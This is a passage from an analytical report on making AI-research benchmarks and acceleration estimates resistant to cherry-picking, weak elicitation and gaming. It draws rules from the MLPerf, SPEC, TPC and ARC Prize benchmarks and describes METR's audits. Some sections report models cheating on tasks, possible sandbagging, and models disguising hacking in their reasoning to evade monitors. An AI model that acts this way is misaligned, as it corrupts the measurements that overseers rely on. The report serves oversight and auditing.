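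LMArena seems to be right about noise, at least once a model has thousands of votes. It also keeps collecting votes on the released model, and because these played no part in the selection, they shrink any inflation due to luck. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. But new votes can't correct for a variant that pleases voters without being more capable. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking.

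Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site. Singh and colleagues also accused the operators of favouring large companies, for instance by showing some companies' models to users up to ten times as often as others'. LMArena answered that any developer could test variants, and that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. A benchmark owner can therefore shift results through such choices without intending to favour anyone.

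Real variants of one model also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so testing 27 of them gives fewer than 27 independent chances of a lucky score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants require the same lead to be convincing as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are. Outsiders can't observe that similarity or the number of variants, so no standard correction works. On another popular leaderboard, 391 of the 394 gaps they checked between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no selection among variants.

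An AI research benchmark with fixed tasks doesn't collect new votes that would correct a lucky score over time. Retesting the chosen variant on tasks that weren't used to choose it would also correct the score, though new research tasks are expensive.

### Making a model look weaker

A company that publishes a benchmark score to win customers wants its model to score as high as possible, so nobody needs to check that it tried hard enough. When the score is used for a safety threshold, the company can benefit from a low score, which may spare it expensive safeguards. An honest high score proves that the model can do the task, but a low score is evidence of inability only if the testers made a serious attempt to get a high one.

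The simplest way to get a low score is to test the agent weakly. Testers can use a basic scaffold, leave out useful tools, stop the agent early or allow it few attempts. An agent that solves a task on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight tries 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, but allowing eight still doubled the best agent's medal rate on MLE-bench. The company can defend each of these choices on grounds of cost. Weak testing is also harder to detect than reward hacking because it leaves no suspicious behaviour in the records.

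A company can also lower its measured acceleration by testing only the models it sells. Its researchers often use stronger models, which speed up its research more. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, rose when METR included unreleased models. Evaluators can get access to such models. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

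Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, by the model or by the people who run the test. A model might do it if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or further training. To check for this in GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether the results could be misleading. METR judged strategic underperformance unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating, which suggests the model did not hide its intentions very well.

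That reassurance may not last. METR (2026) took GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour as a fairly good sign, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Training can teach them to do this, and Rogero describes evidence that when developers penalise a model for revealing a hack in its reasoning, it may keep hacking and disguise the reasoning. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning.

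### How a biased score changes an acceleration estimate

A few hacked runs can move a time horizon a long way, because they tend to matter most on the longest tasks, where honest successes are rare. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of five lengths, and six of its failures on the longer tasks become successes through hacking:

| Time the task takes a person | Honest successes out of 10 | Successes including hacks |
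|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 6 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 4 |
| **Fitted 50% time horizon** | **4 hours** | **8.6 hours** |

Hacking six of 50 runs more than doubles the measured horizon. If the company's horizon without hacked runs doubled twice in each of the last two years, it would appear to have doubled about 3.1 times in the second year, and the company would report an acceleration of 1.55x although its pace had not changed.

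METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
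| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 16 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule can underestimate a model, because it gives no credit when the model is caught cheating on a task it could have solved honestly. The lower score benefits a developer that wants to stay under a threshold.

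The effect on acceleration depends on when the bias occurs. Take the earlier example of a company whose best score rose from 126 to 150 over two years and then to 168 in the third, an acceleration of 1.5x. An error of 3 points has very different effects depending on which scores it changes:

| Error in the scores | Baseline gain per year | Latest gain per year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
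| None | 12 | 18 | 1.5x |
| All scores 3 points too high | 12 | 18 | 1.5x |
| Latest score 3 points too high | 12 | 21 | 1.75x |
| Latest score 3 points too low | 12 | 15 | 1.25x |
| Middle score 3 points too high | 13.5 | 15 | 1.1x |
| Middle score 3 points too low | 10.5 | 21 | 2x |
| Error grows by 3 points every year | 15 | 21 | 1.4x |

A constant bias in scores doesn't affect measured acceleration or METR's doubling time. A company that always reports the best of 27 variants will overstate every score but not its acceleration. Suppose instead that it reported single tests during the baseline period and the best of 27 later. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, only the latest score would be inflated, by about 4 points. A steady 12 points a year would then look like 16 points a year, or an acceleration of 1.33x. A bias that grows at the same rate throughout makes the acceleration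 look closer to 1x.

Raising a score can therefore lower an acceleration estimate. If models from the end of the baseline period look too strong, the developer appears to have accelerated less. A developer near a threshold could retest those older models with a modern scaffold and more attempts, and present this as better elicitation. Even if each of the older scores were accurate, the estimate would be too low unless the developer tested its newest models just as thoroughly.

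## Rules that make results comparable

Computer industry benchmark bodies set most of the test conditions in advance, which leaves vendors less room to choose convenient ones. They define the workload, what a vendor may change, what it must disclose and which products qualify. But they wrote these rules for customers, who want to know how fast a product is. People applying a risk threshold want to know what a company can do with everything it has, including models it does not sell. Some of the rules therefore need to change for this purpose, and one needs to be almost reversed.

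### Closed and open divisions

Without rules about which model to train, a vendor could get the fastest time in MLPerf's training tests by choosing a model that is easier to train, and customers would learn little about its chips. For each test, MLCommons therefore publishes a reference implementation, a working program that defines the task. In the closed division, submitters may rewrite the program to suit their hardware but must keep the same model, data processing and training method. In the open division, they may change the model or the method.

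MLPerf's submission rules, as of May 2024, require submitters in both divisions to provide enough source code for others to reproduce the result. Training entries in the open division must also disclose their model, settings and evaluation method, even though these need not match the reference. If a system is not yet on sale, its maker can keep some of the software secret but must identify it, for example with a checksum, a short string of characters computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Submitters can also adopt a rival's training settings during the review period if they declare it by a deadline, which reduces the disadvantage for vendors with fewer engineers to tune their systems.

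MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set separate rules for how companies advertise their results. Anyone who compares an open result with a closed one must identify every way the open result would not qualify as closed. Companies may not compare results from incompatible versions of a test, and they must label any result that MLCommons has not reviewed as unverified. They may combine several results into their own score, but may not call it official.

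Copying that last rule would not be enough for a benchmark body for AI research, because an acceleration estimate is itself a combined score. If the body certified only the raw results, the company could still choose the baseline period and the models to include. The body would need to fix those in advance, along with the formula.

### What a closed division for AI research would fix

A closed division for AI research tests would need at least six rules:

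| Condition | Possible rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Every model uses the same published scaffold and tools | Scores partly measure a developer's skill at building scaffolds |
| Tokens | A limit on how much the model may write, including its reasoning | A developer can buy a higher score with longer reasoning |
| Compute | The same number and type of chips for the agent's experiments | An agent with more chips can test more ideas |
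| Wall-clock time | Several fixed deadlines, with human experts working to the same ones | On RE-Bench, agents beat experts at two hours and lost at 32 |
| Attempts | A fixed number, with every result reported | Eight tries doubled the best agent's medal rate on MLE-bench |
| Internet access | None, or a saved copy of the web from a set date | Agents can find published solutions |

The reference implementation would be the scaffold and a model with publicly downloadable weights. Testers at each site would first run that model and check that it got its known score. If it did not, their setup would differ somehow, and they could find the fault before testing a model whose true score nobody knows.

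Some of these limits are awkward to define. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so a million tokens is more text for one model than for another. A limit in dollars avoids this, but an internal model has no retail price. Chip-hours are probably the best unit for internal models, although the company would have to reveal how much computing power its model uses.

### One model with two scores

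The scaffold is the hardest condition to standardize fairly. ARC-AGI-3 is a well-documented example, although it does not test AI research. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. It scores well by finishing in few moves compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, gave every model the same simple scaffold, or harness, at the launch in March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported.

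OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material (compaction). With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

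ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That aim is reasonable, but the same harness does not handicap every model equally. OpenAI had trained its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning may have hurt them more than it hurt models trained differently.

By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both kinds of result. Its standard harness is still the same for everyone, while its provider adapter uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the later ones:

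| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while OpenAI's and Google's models are nearly tied with the adapter. The choice of harness can also distort a trend. OpenAI's score on the standard harness rose by 55 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would show a rise of 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% figure when it announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

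ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before it acted. On the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning off. The effect of a token limit could therefore depend heavily on the scaffold, so organisers would have to choose the two together. On the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort, but this may be noise because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

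Spending limits can also go out of date quickly. ARC Prize's policy caps each evaluation run at $10,000, but the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. Runs with more reasoning did not always cost more. The maximum-effort run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 and the low-effort run about $38,000, perhaps because a model that reasons less wastes more moves.

### Base and peak results

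SPEC has a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. If every vendor had to use the same compiler, the processors it suited best would have an advantage. SPEC therefore lets vendors choose their own compiler but restricts how they use it. In SPEC CPU 2017, a vendor must report a base result, for which it compiles all the programs written in a given language with the same options in the same order. It can also report a peak result, for which it may choose different options for each program, and may run a program once and then recompile it using data from that run.

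SPEC also requires every optimisation to help a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark, and it has withdrawn results that broke this rule. Narrow optimisations affected scores on its first suite, from 1989, which included a program called matrix300 that spent nearly all its time on one line of code. Improved compilers made matrix300 run about nine times faster on one IBM workstation. This raised the overall score by about 25%, because the score was the geometric mean of ten programs (the tenth root of 9 is 1.25). SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite.

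An AI research benchmark could use the same distinction. For a base result, the developer would choose its own scaffold and settings but use them unchanged on every task, and it could not adjust them after seeing how the agent did. For a peak result, it could write special prompts or tools for each task. OpenAI's two settings would be allowed in a base result, since they apply to any long piece of work and are already part of its products.

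A base result of this kind is probably more useful for a risk threshold than a result from one scaffold imposed on every developer. It avoids the argument over which scaffold is neutral, and still prevents developers from tuning their setups to each task. But when two companies' scores differ, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the scaffold. That matters to a customer choosing between them, but much less to someone judging whether one company has crossed its own threshold.

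### Benchmark specials

A developer could still design a scaffold that works unchanged on every task in the benchmark and on nothing else. The TPC faced this problem in 1993. Its TPC-A test imitated simple bank transactions that each updated a few balances and added a line to a history file. Oracle's database had an option called discrete transactions, which ran short, simple transactions faster by skipping the records a database normally keeps for undoing changes. In April, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the option just to raise its TPC-A results. Oracle denied this and pointed out that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention benchmark specials (features added only to improve benchmark results).

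Oracle was right about the rules, so the TPC changed them later that year. It banned any product or technique whose main purpose is to improve TPC results and that has no matching use in real work. Since purpose is hard to prove, the TPC also listed questions for judging a suspected benchmark special. They include whether the vendor documents and supports the feature or discourages customers from using it, whether restrictions make it useless outside the test, and whether any customers use it. No single answer is decisive, and the TPC does not require certainty.

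One case from ARC-AGI-3 is easy to judge by this standard. The Decoder reported that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A harder case is Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, against an official score of 30.16%. Anyone can use the software, which counts in its favour, but it may still have been tuned for these games. The best check would be to freeze the software and run it on games its makers have never seen.

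AI research needs a substitute for the TPC's question about customers, because a company may never sell its best internal tools. Testers could ask whether the company's researchers use the scaffold in their ordinary work, and check the answer against usage logs. If they do, the score should count, even if nobody outside the company can buy the scaffold.

A ban on benchmark specials could also help a developer that wants a low score, because it could call an effective scaffold a special and exclude it from the results. To prevent this, the body running the benchmark could require evidence that a scaffold fails to help on new tasks of the same kind before excluding it.

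### Which score matters for a risk threshold

If ARC-AGI-3 did measure research ability, the 100% score would be a better guide than the 70.3% to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because a company's researchers have no reason to use a harness that discards the model's reasoning. OpenAI recommends that outside testers use the same settings as its products. A developer that relied on the lower score would base its safeguards on a weaker system than the one its staff use.

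The 100% score is no use for measuring the rate of progress, however. With the adapter, OpenAI's score rose by only 0.1 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra because it was already near the maximum. On the standard harness it rose by 7.6 points. A harness that limits models can therefore keep a benchmark useful for comparing them after better setups have saturated it. But some of the progress on that harness comes from handling poor memory better, which may have little to do with research.

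Scaffolds also improve over time, and it isn't obvious whether an acceleration estimate should include those improvements. Suppose a company tests its best models from two successive years with the scaffolds from both years, on a scale like the ECI:

| | 2025 scaffold | 2026 scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 model** | 140 | 144 |
| **2026 model** | 150 | 158 |

The gain is 10 points with the old scaffold, 14 with the new one, and 18 if each model uses the scaffold of its own year. If the baseline rate was 9 points a year by every method, the acceleration is 1.1x, 1.6x or 2x. The company could reach a 2x threshold or stay far below it depending on which scaffolds it used.

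The 18-point gain seems the right one for a threshold, because better scaffolds make AI more useful for research, just as better models do. Using it is only fair if the 2025 scaffold was the best in use in 2025. Reporting all four scores would let outsiders see how much the answer depends on this choice. To produce them, a company has to keep its old models and scaffolds working.

### How to class internal models

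MLPerf also groups results by whether customers can get the system. Its three categories have rough equivalents for AI models:

| MLPerf category | Requirement | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy or rent the system, and at least one already has | A model on general sale |
| Preview | The submitter commits to making the system available by a deadline | A model that the developer plans to release |
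| Research, Development or Internal (RDI) | The system does not meet the other requirements | A model that only the developer's staff use |

A vendor could abuse the Preview category by publishing an excellent result for a machine that never goes on sale. To prevent this, MLPerf's rules require the vendor to submit the system again as Available by the next round, or by the first round held at least 140 days after the original submission, whichever is later. If the vendor doesn't, or the system performs worse by more than noise could explain, the Preview result becomes invalid. Vendors can't easily avoid this by choosing the RDI category, because they then have to wait at least 221 days before submitting the same components as Available.

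A Preview rule would be a good rule for AI companies' advertising. It would have required Meta to match the Chatbot Arena score of its customised Llama 4 entry with the model it released, or lose the result.

The rule would do harm if results were used for a risk threshold. A company may hold back a model because it is dangerous, release a cheaper version that scores lower, or add safeguards that make the released model refuse some tasks. In each case, voiding the earlier result would remove evidence that the company had a more capable system. Customers can usually ignore RDI results, but the strongest internal model matters most for acceleration.

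A benchmark for AI research should therefore count internal models in full but confirm their results differently. The company could record a checksum of the model's weights when it submits a result. An independent tester could later use the checksum to confirm that it had the same model, then check that the model got a similar score. If the later score was much higher, the body running the benchmark would replace the original result and recalculate any acceleration estimate that used it. Because the company could follow all these rules and still submit a weaker model, it would also have to name the strongest model its researchers were using on the date of the test and say when most of them got access to it.

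### Hidden tasks

Most of these rules do little good if a developer can train its model on the test. MLCommons therefore lets developers practise on one set of 12,000 prompts from AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and keeps another 12,000 hidden for official results.

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the official scores of commercial models, and only a few trusted people have access to the fully private set. The semi-private set exists because companies run their leading models on their own servers, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks. Companies must agree not to keep the data, and ARC Prize normally turns off web search so that models cannot leak the tasks. It still expects some leakage over time.

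ARC Prize checks whether models have trained on its tasks by comparing their scores on the public and semi-private sets. A model that has trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on hidden tasks of equal difficulty, and a narrowing gap can mean that the hidden tasks have leaked too. However, the two sets are rarely equally hard. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 but up to 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where a moderate amount of cheating could therefore go unnoticed.

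Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI research tasks. An agent may spend days reading a task's code and running experiments, and if it is an internal model, this probably happens on the company's own computers. Others must then trust the company not to keep the data, even though it benefits from a particular score. The tasks are also few and distinctive, so an engineer who saw one could describe it to a colleague in a sentence.

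Hidden tasks also cost more. ARC Prize recruited members of the public to check that people could solve its puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people with no special training. For ARC-AGI-3, each attempt at a game cost about $13 before bonuses. One expert attempt at a 32-hour research task, at $150 an hour, would cost $4,800, or about 375 times as much. A practice set as large as the hidden one would double the cost.

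Keeping tasks hidden also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The repaired KernelBench scoring program rejected every legitimate solution, and this fault would have been much harder to catch if outsiders had been unable to examine the program. Organisers could publish each hidden set after retiring it, so that others could check it and correct old scores.

In AlgoPerf, the MLCommons benchmark for training algorithms, entrants know the main workloads, but the organisers choose some variants at random after the entrants have frozen their code. Similarly, for a task such as speeding up a training script, organisers could change the model, the data or the number of chips each round so that a memorised solution would no longer work well. They would need to check that the variants were equally difficult, because better results on an easier one would look like progress.

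### Replacing tasks as models improve

Hidden or not, the tasks eventually become too easy. MLPerf's typical schedule for adding a benchmark starts 28 weeks before submissions are due:

| Weeks before submission | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 | Decide how many benchmarks the group can handle |
| 26 | Choose the subject |
| 24 | Begin drafting the benchmark and form an advisory board |
| 20 | Get the board's approval and freeze the model |
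| 16 | Finish the code, apart from bug fixes |
| 12 | Supply reference data on how training should progress |
| 4 | Stop fixing bugs |

Review takes nearly four more weeks, so the first results appear a little over seven months after the start. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about fourfold by then. If the organisers chose tasks on which the best model succeeded half the time, its successor would succeed on about 77% of them when the first results came out. This estimate uses the same success curve as the earlier example. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% with the adapter in about six months, less time than MLPerf takes to add a test.

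Organisers could start with much harder tasks. For a benchmark to remain at the 50% level a year after its first results, its tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the current horizon. METR puts that horizon at 27 hours, so each task would take one person about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Organisers would have to estimate the length of such tasks, because nobody could time people on them before the benchmark was due.

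The schedule could be shorter, but some of the steps have good reasons. The advisory board brings in people who are not submitting results, and the weeks of bug fixing give vendors time to find faults before the scores count. The faults that BenchJack found in popular agent benchmarks suggest that AI research tests need more of this checking. AI agents can already do part of it. A benchmark body could also prepare several new tasks in parallel instead of waiting for the old ones to saturate. Faisal reports that ARC Prize replaces its benchmark about once a year and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

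Frequent replacement makes acceleration harder to measure, because an estimate usually has to link several benchmark versions to reach back to its baseline period. MLCommons can forbid comparisons between incompatible versions because a customer choosing a computer needs only this year's results. Even so, MLPerf's working groups add at most two benchmarks per round and usually aim for one or none, so many tests carry over from one round to the next. An AI research benchmark could do the same by replacing perhaps a quarter of its tasks each time and running several older models on the new ones. The older models' scores would show how hard the new tasks were compared with those they replaced. This only works if developers preserve the older models and keep giving testers access after withdrawing them from sale.

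## Checking submissions and auditing developers

A developer could break most of these rules unnoticed if nobody checked its results. Software can check that a submission is complete, other engineers can read the code, and an auditor can run the test again. Someone can also examine the company, including its records, staff and the results it chose not to submit.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
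|---|---|---|
| Automatic validation | Missing files, settings outside the limits, inconsistent timings | A false result in a well-formed log |
| Inspection of code by peers | Forbidden shortcuts, changes to the workload | Differences between the code submitted and the code that ran |
| Re-run by an auditor | Results that nobody can reproduce, lucky runs, misdescribed systems | A weaker model entered in place of the strongest |
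| Examination of the organisation | Omitted models, unreported tests, other causes of a result | Whatever the company did not record or will not show |

Computer benchmark bodies seldom need to examine the company that sells a machine, because customers care about the machine. An acceleration estimate describes the company itself, so examining the company is the most important check for these estimates. It is also the check with the fewest established methods.

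### How MLPerf checks a result

Vendors entering MLPerf upload their results to a website that unpacks the files, runs a checking program and displays the scores or any errors. The files must include detailed logs, a description of the system, instructions for repeating the run, and the code that connects the system to MLPerf's load generator, which sends queries and times the answers. If an accuracy log is too big to upload, vendors submit a shortened version and keep the original in case reviewers ask for it. After the deadline, the other submitters have a week to review all the files and raise objections. They are good at this because many of them have spent months tuning the same workload.

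Reading the code does not prove that the system behaved properly during the test. In an ordinary timed run, for instance, the load generator doesn't record the answers. A vendor could return careless answers when MLPerf measures speed and careful ones when it measures accuracy. MLPerf's inference suite, which times trained models, therefore includes compliance tests:

| Test | What the submitter does | What it would expose | Equivalent for an AI agent |
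|---|---|---|---|
| TEST01 | Records a random sample of answers during a timed run and compares them with the accuracy run | A system that cuts corners only when timed | Compare the agent's work in tests with its work in ordinary use |
| TEST04 | Sends the same query repeatedly | A system that stores answers instead of computing them | Repeat a task with the details changed |
| TEST05 | Repeats the run with different random seeds | A system tuned to the official sequence of queries | Repeat the tasks from new random starting points |

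Submitters run these tests on their own machines, so a vendor could fake the logs, but it would have to commit outright fraud instead of exploiting a gap in the rules.

MLPerf's training tests need a different check. A vendor's training time depends on how fast its machines process the data and on how many passes through the data, or epochs, the model needs to reach the target quality. In the closed division, only processing speed should differ much, because everyone trains the same model in the same way. MLCommons therefore runs the reference implementation many times at each of several batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes between adjustments) and records how many epochs it needs. It tests several sizes because larger batches usually require more epochs. These records are called reference convergence points. A submission fails the check if its model reaches the target quality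 in significantly fewer epochs than the reference did.

Suppose 20 reference runs needed 40 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A vendor submits ten runs with the same spread and an average of 38. The standard error of the difference is √(2²/20 + 2²/10), or about 0.77 epochs, so the vendor's runs are 2.6 standard errors faster. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the check would flag the submission. Ten runs averaging 39.2 epochs would pass.

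The flag does not identify the cause. The vendor might have changed the training method, let test data leak into the training data, or run the job 50 times and kept the best ten. The vendor has to give the review committee a satisfactory explanation. MLPerf checks only for learning that is too fast, since a vendor whose model learns slowly harms only itself. When a result is compared with a risk threshold, a developer could gain from a poor one, so a similar check would have to flag results that are unexpectedly poor as well as those that are unexpectedly good.

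MLCommons also audits up to two systems in each inference round. It chooses one at random, by drawing a submitter and then one of that submitter's systems, and the review committee can pick another. An auditor with no conflict of interest gets two days with the hardware under a nondisclosure agreement. The first day is for an agreed list of tests, and the second is for following up on odd results. In a round with 20 submitters, each would have only a 5% chance of a random audit, so submitters are probably deterred more by the chance that a rival will notice a problem and ask the committee to investigate.

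Only closed-division systems that customers can already buy are eligible for these audits. A benchmark for AI research could not copy that rule, because it would exempt a company's strongest internal models.

### The TPC's auditors and disclosure reports

The TPC relies more heavily on auditors. Before a vendor can publish a result on one of the main TPC benchmarks, an independent auditor certified by the TPC has to verify it. The auditor checks the configuration, the measurements, and whether the database protects its data as the rules require. In TPC-C, the order-processing test that replaced TPC-A, this includes interrupting the system while it is running, as a power cut would, and checking that every completed transaction survived. Without this check, a vendor could get a faster result by not saving data reliably.

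The vendor must also publish a full disclosure report. It lists the hardware and software with their prices, the settings the vendor changed from their defaults, and the code that sets up the database. Another company should be able to use the report to rebuild the system and repeat the test. The report includes the auditor's signed letter, so readers know who checked the result and what they checked.

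For its newer Express benchmarks, the TPC supplies ready-to-run test software, and a panel of members can review a result instead of an auditor. Vendors make fewer choices in these tests, so there is less to check. A benchmark that let AI developers bring their own scaffolds would be much closer to TPC-C and would need auditors.

An auditor can only apply the rules that exist, so an audit could not have settled the argument over Oracle's discrete transactions.

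### Checking the work of an agent

To check an agent's run, an auditor needs the full transcript: every command the agent gave, every file it changed, what the computer returned, and the model's written reasoning. An agent that works for days can produce a very large transcript, and an internal model's transcript may contain company secrets. As MLPerf allows for large accuracy logs, the developer could keep the original and submit a checksum, so that it could not edit the transcript unnoticed before an auditor asked for it.

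Developers would have to keep transcripts much longer than benchmark bodies usually keep their evidence. MLPerf, for example, deletes its private submission files when the next round's results come out. METR's baseline for Anthropic began in March 2024, more than two and a half years before METR published its estimate. If a company has deleted the transcripts from its baseline period, nobody can check whether its older models cheated more or less than its newer ones.

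Auditors rarely have time to read every transcript, so their choice of which to read matters. In the earlier example, an agent more than doubled its time horizon by hacking six of 50 runs, all on tasks of eight or 16 hours. An auditor who read ten transcripts at random would see about one hack on average, and would miss all six 24% of the time. The agent succeeded in exactly ten runs on tasks of those lengths, and an auditor who read those ten instead would see all six hacks.

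AI can do the first reading of the transcripts, as it did when METR tested GPT-5. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of cheating runs but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 30 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, it would flag 27 cheating runs and about 49 honest ones. People would then need to read about 76 transcripts instead of 1,000, but they shouldn't count every flagged run as cheating, because most of them are honest. They should also read some of the unflagged runs to estimate how much the reviewer misses, especially if models learn to disguise their reasoning.

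Another check, similar to ARC Prize's comparison of public and hidden tasks, is to run the agent on new tasks of the same kind. This takes many tasks. If an agent succeeds on 70% of 30 old tasks and 50% of 30 new ones, the gap is 20 percentage points but its standard error is about 12, so the evidence of a real difference is weak. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 7 points and the same gap would be convincing. That would require 200 long research tasks, and few benchmarks have close to even 100.

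Auditors could also look for implausibly good scores, as MLPerf does with its convergence points. On some tasks, the hardware limits how fast a run can finish. If a training job needs 6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and the chips can do at most 10¹⁵ per second, it will take at least ten minutes. A script that finishes in four minutes either skips some of the training or does it with less arithmetic, and someone should read the code to find out which.

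Most research tasks have no such limit, but an auditor can predict a model's score from its results on other benchmarks, using the same kind of curve as a capability index. If a model is predicted to solve about 20 of 40 tasks, with a standard deviation of roughly 3, a result of 30 would be suspicious. So would a result of 10, which could come from weak elicitation or sandbagging. An auditor should not reject either result automatically. MLPerf's organizers can presume that a very fast training run broke the rules because they know how the reference method behaves, but a new AI model may be much better than anyone predicted.

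### METR's review of a staff survey

An auditor who confirms every benchmark score behind an acceleration estimate could still miss the main problem, such as an omitted model, an unusual baseline or a weak argument from the scores to the conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented attempt to check for such problems.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR considered the survey very weak evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026).

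The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have recorded unanimous support for a conclusion that none of them really supported.

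The wording might also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that staff may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

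Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five did not directly answer the question in the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may be right, but it is the company's interpretation rather than a survey response. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR published a second version of its review without this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

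METR also found a gap in the argument. A survey about replacing entry-level staff would not rule out that AI might dramatically speed up progress without completely replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports that it was automating any important field, and METR had run its own tests on the model. This kind of outside evidence does not exist for a model that only the company's staff use, so an auditor who finds the company's evidence inadequate has much less other evidence to rely on.

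METR's recommendations were easy to carry out. Anthropic could let people give any percentage, or at least offer an option such as "<1%". It could survey more people, use neutral wording, and report how much access each person had to the model. METR also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

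METR examined the evidence much more directly in its next investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and produced the 1.9x estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the other evidence it examined, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

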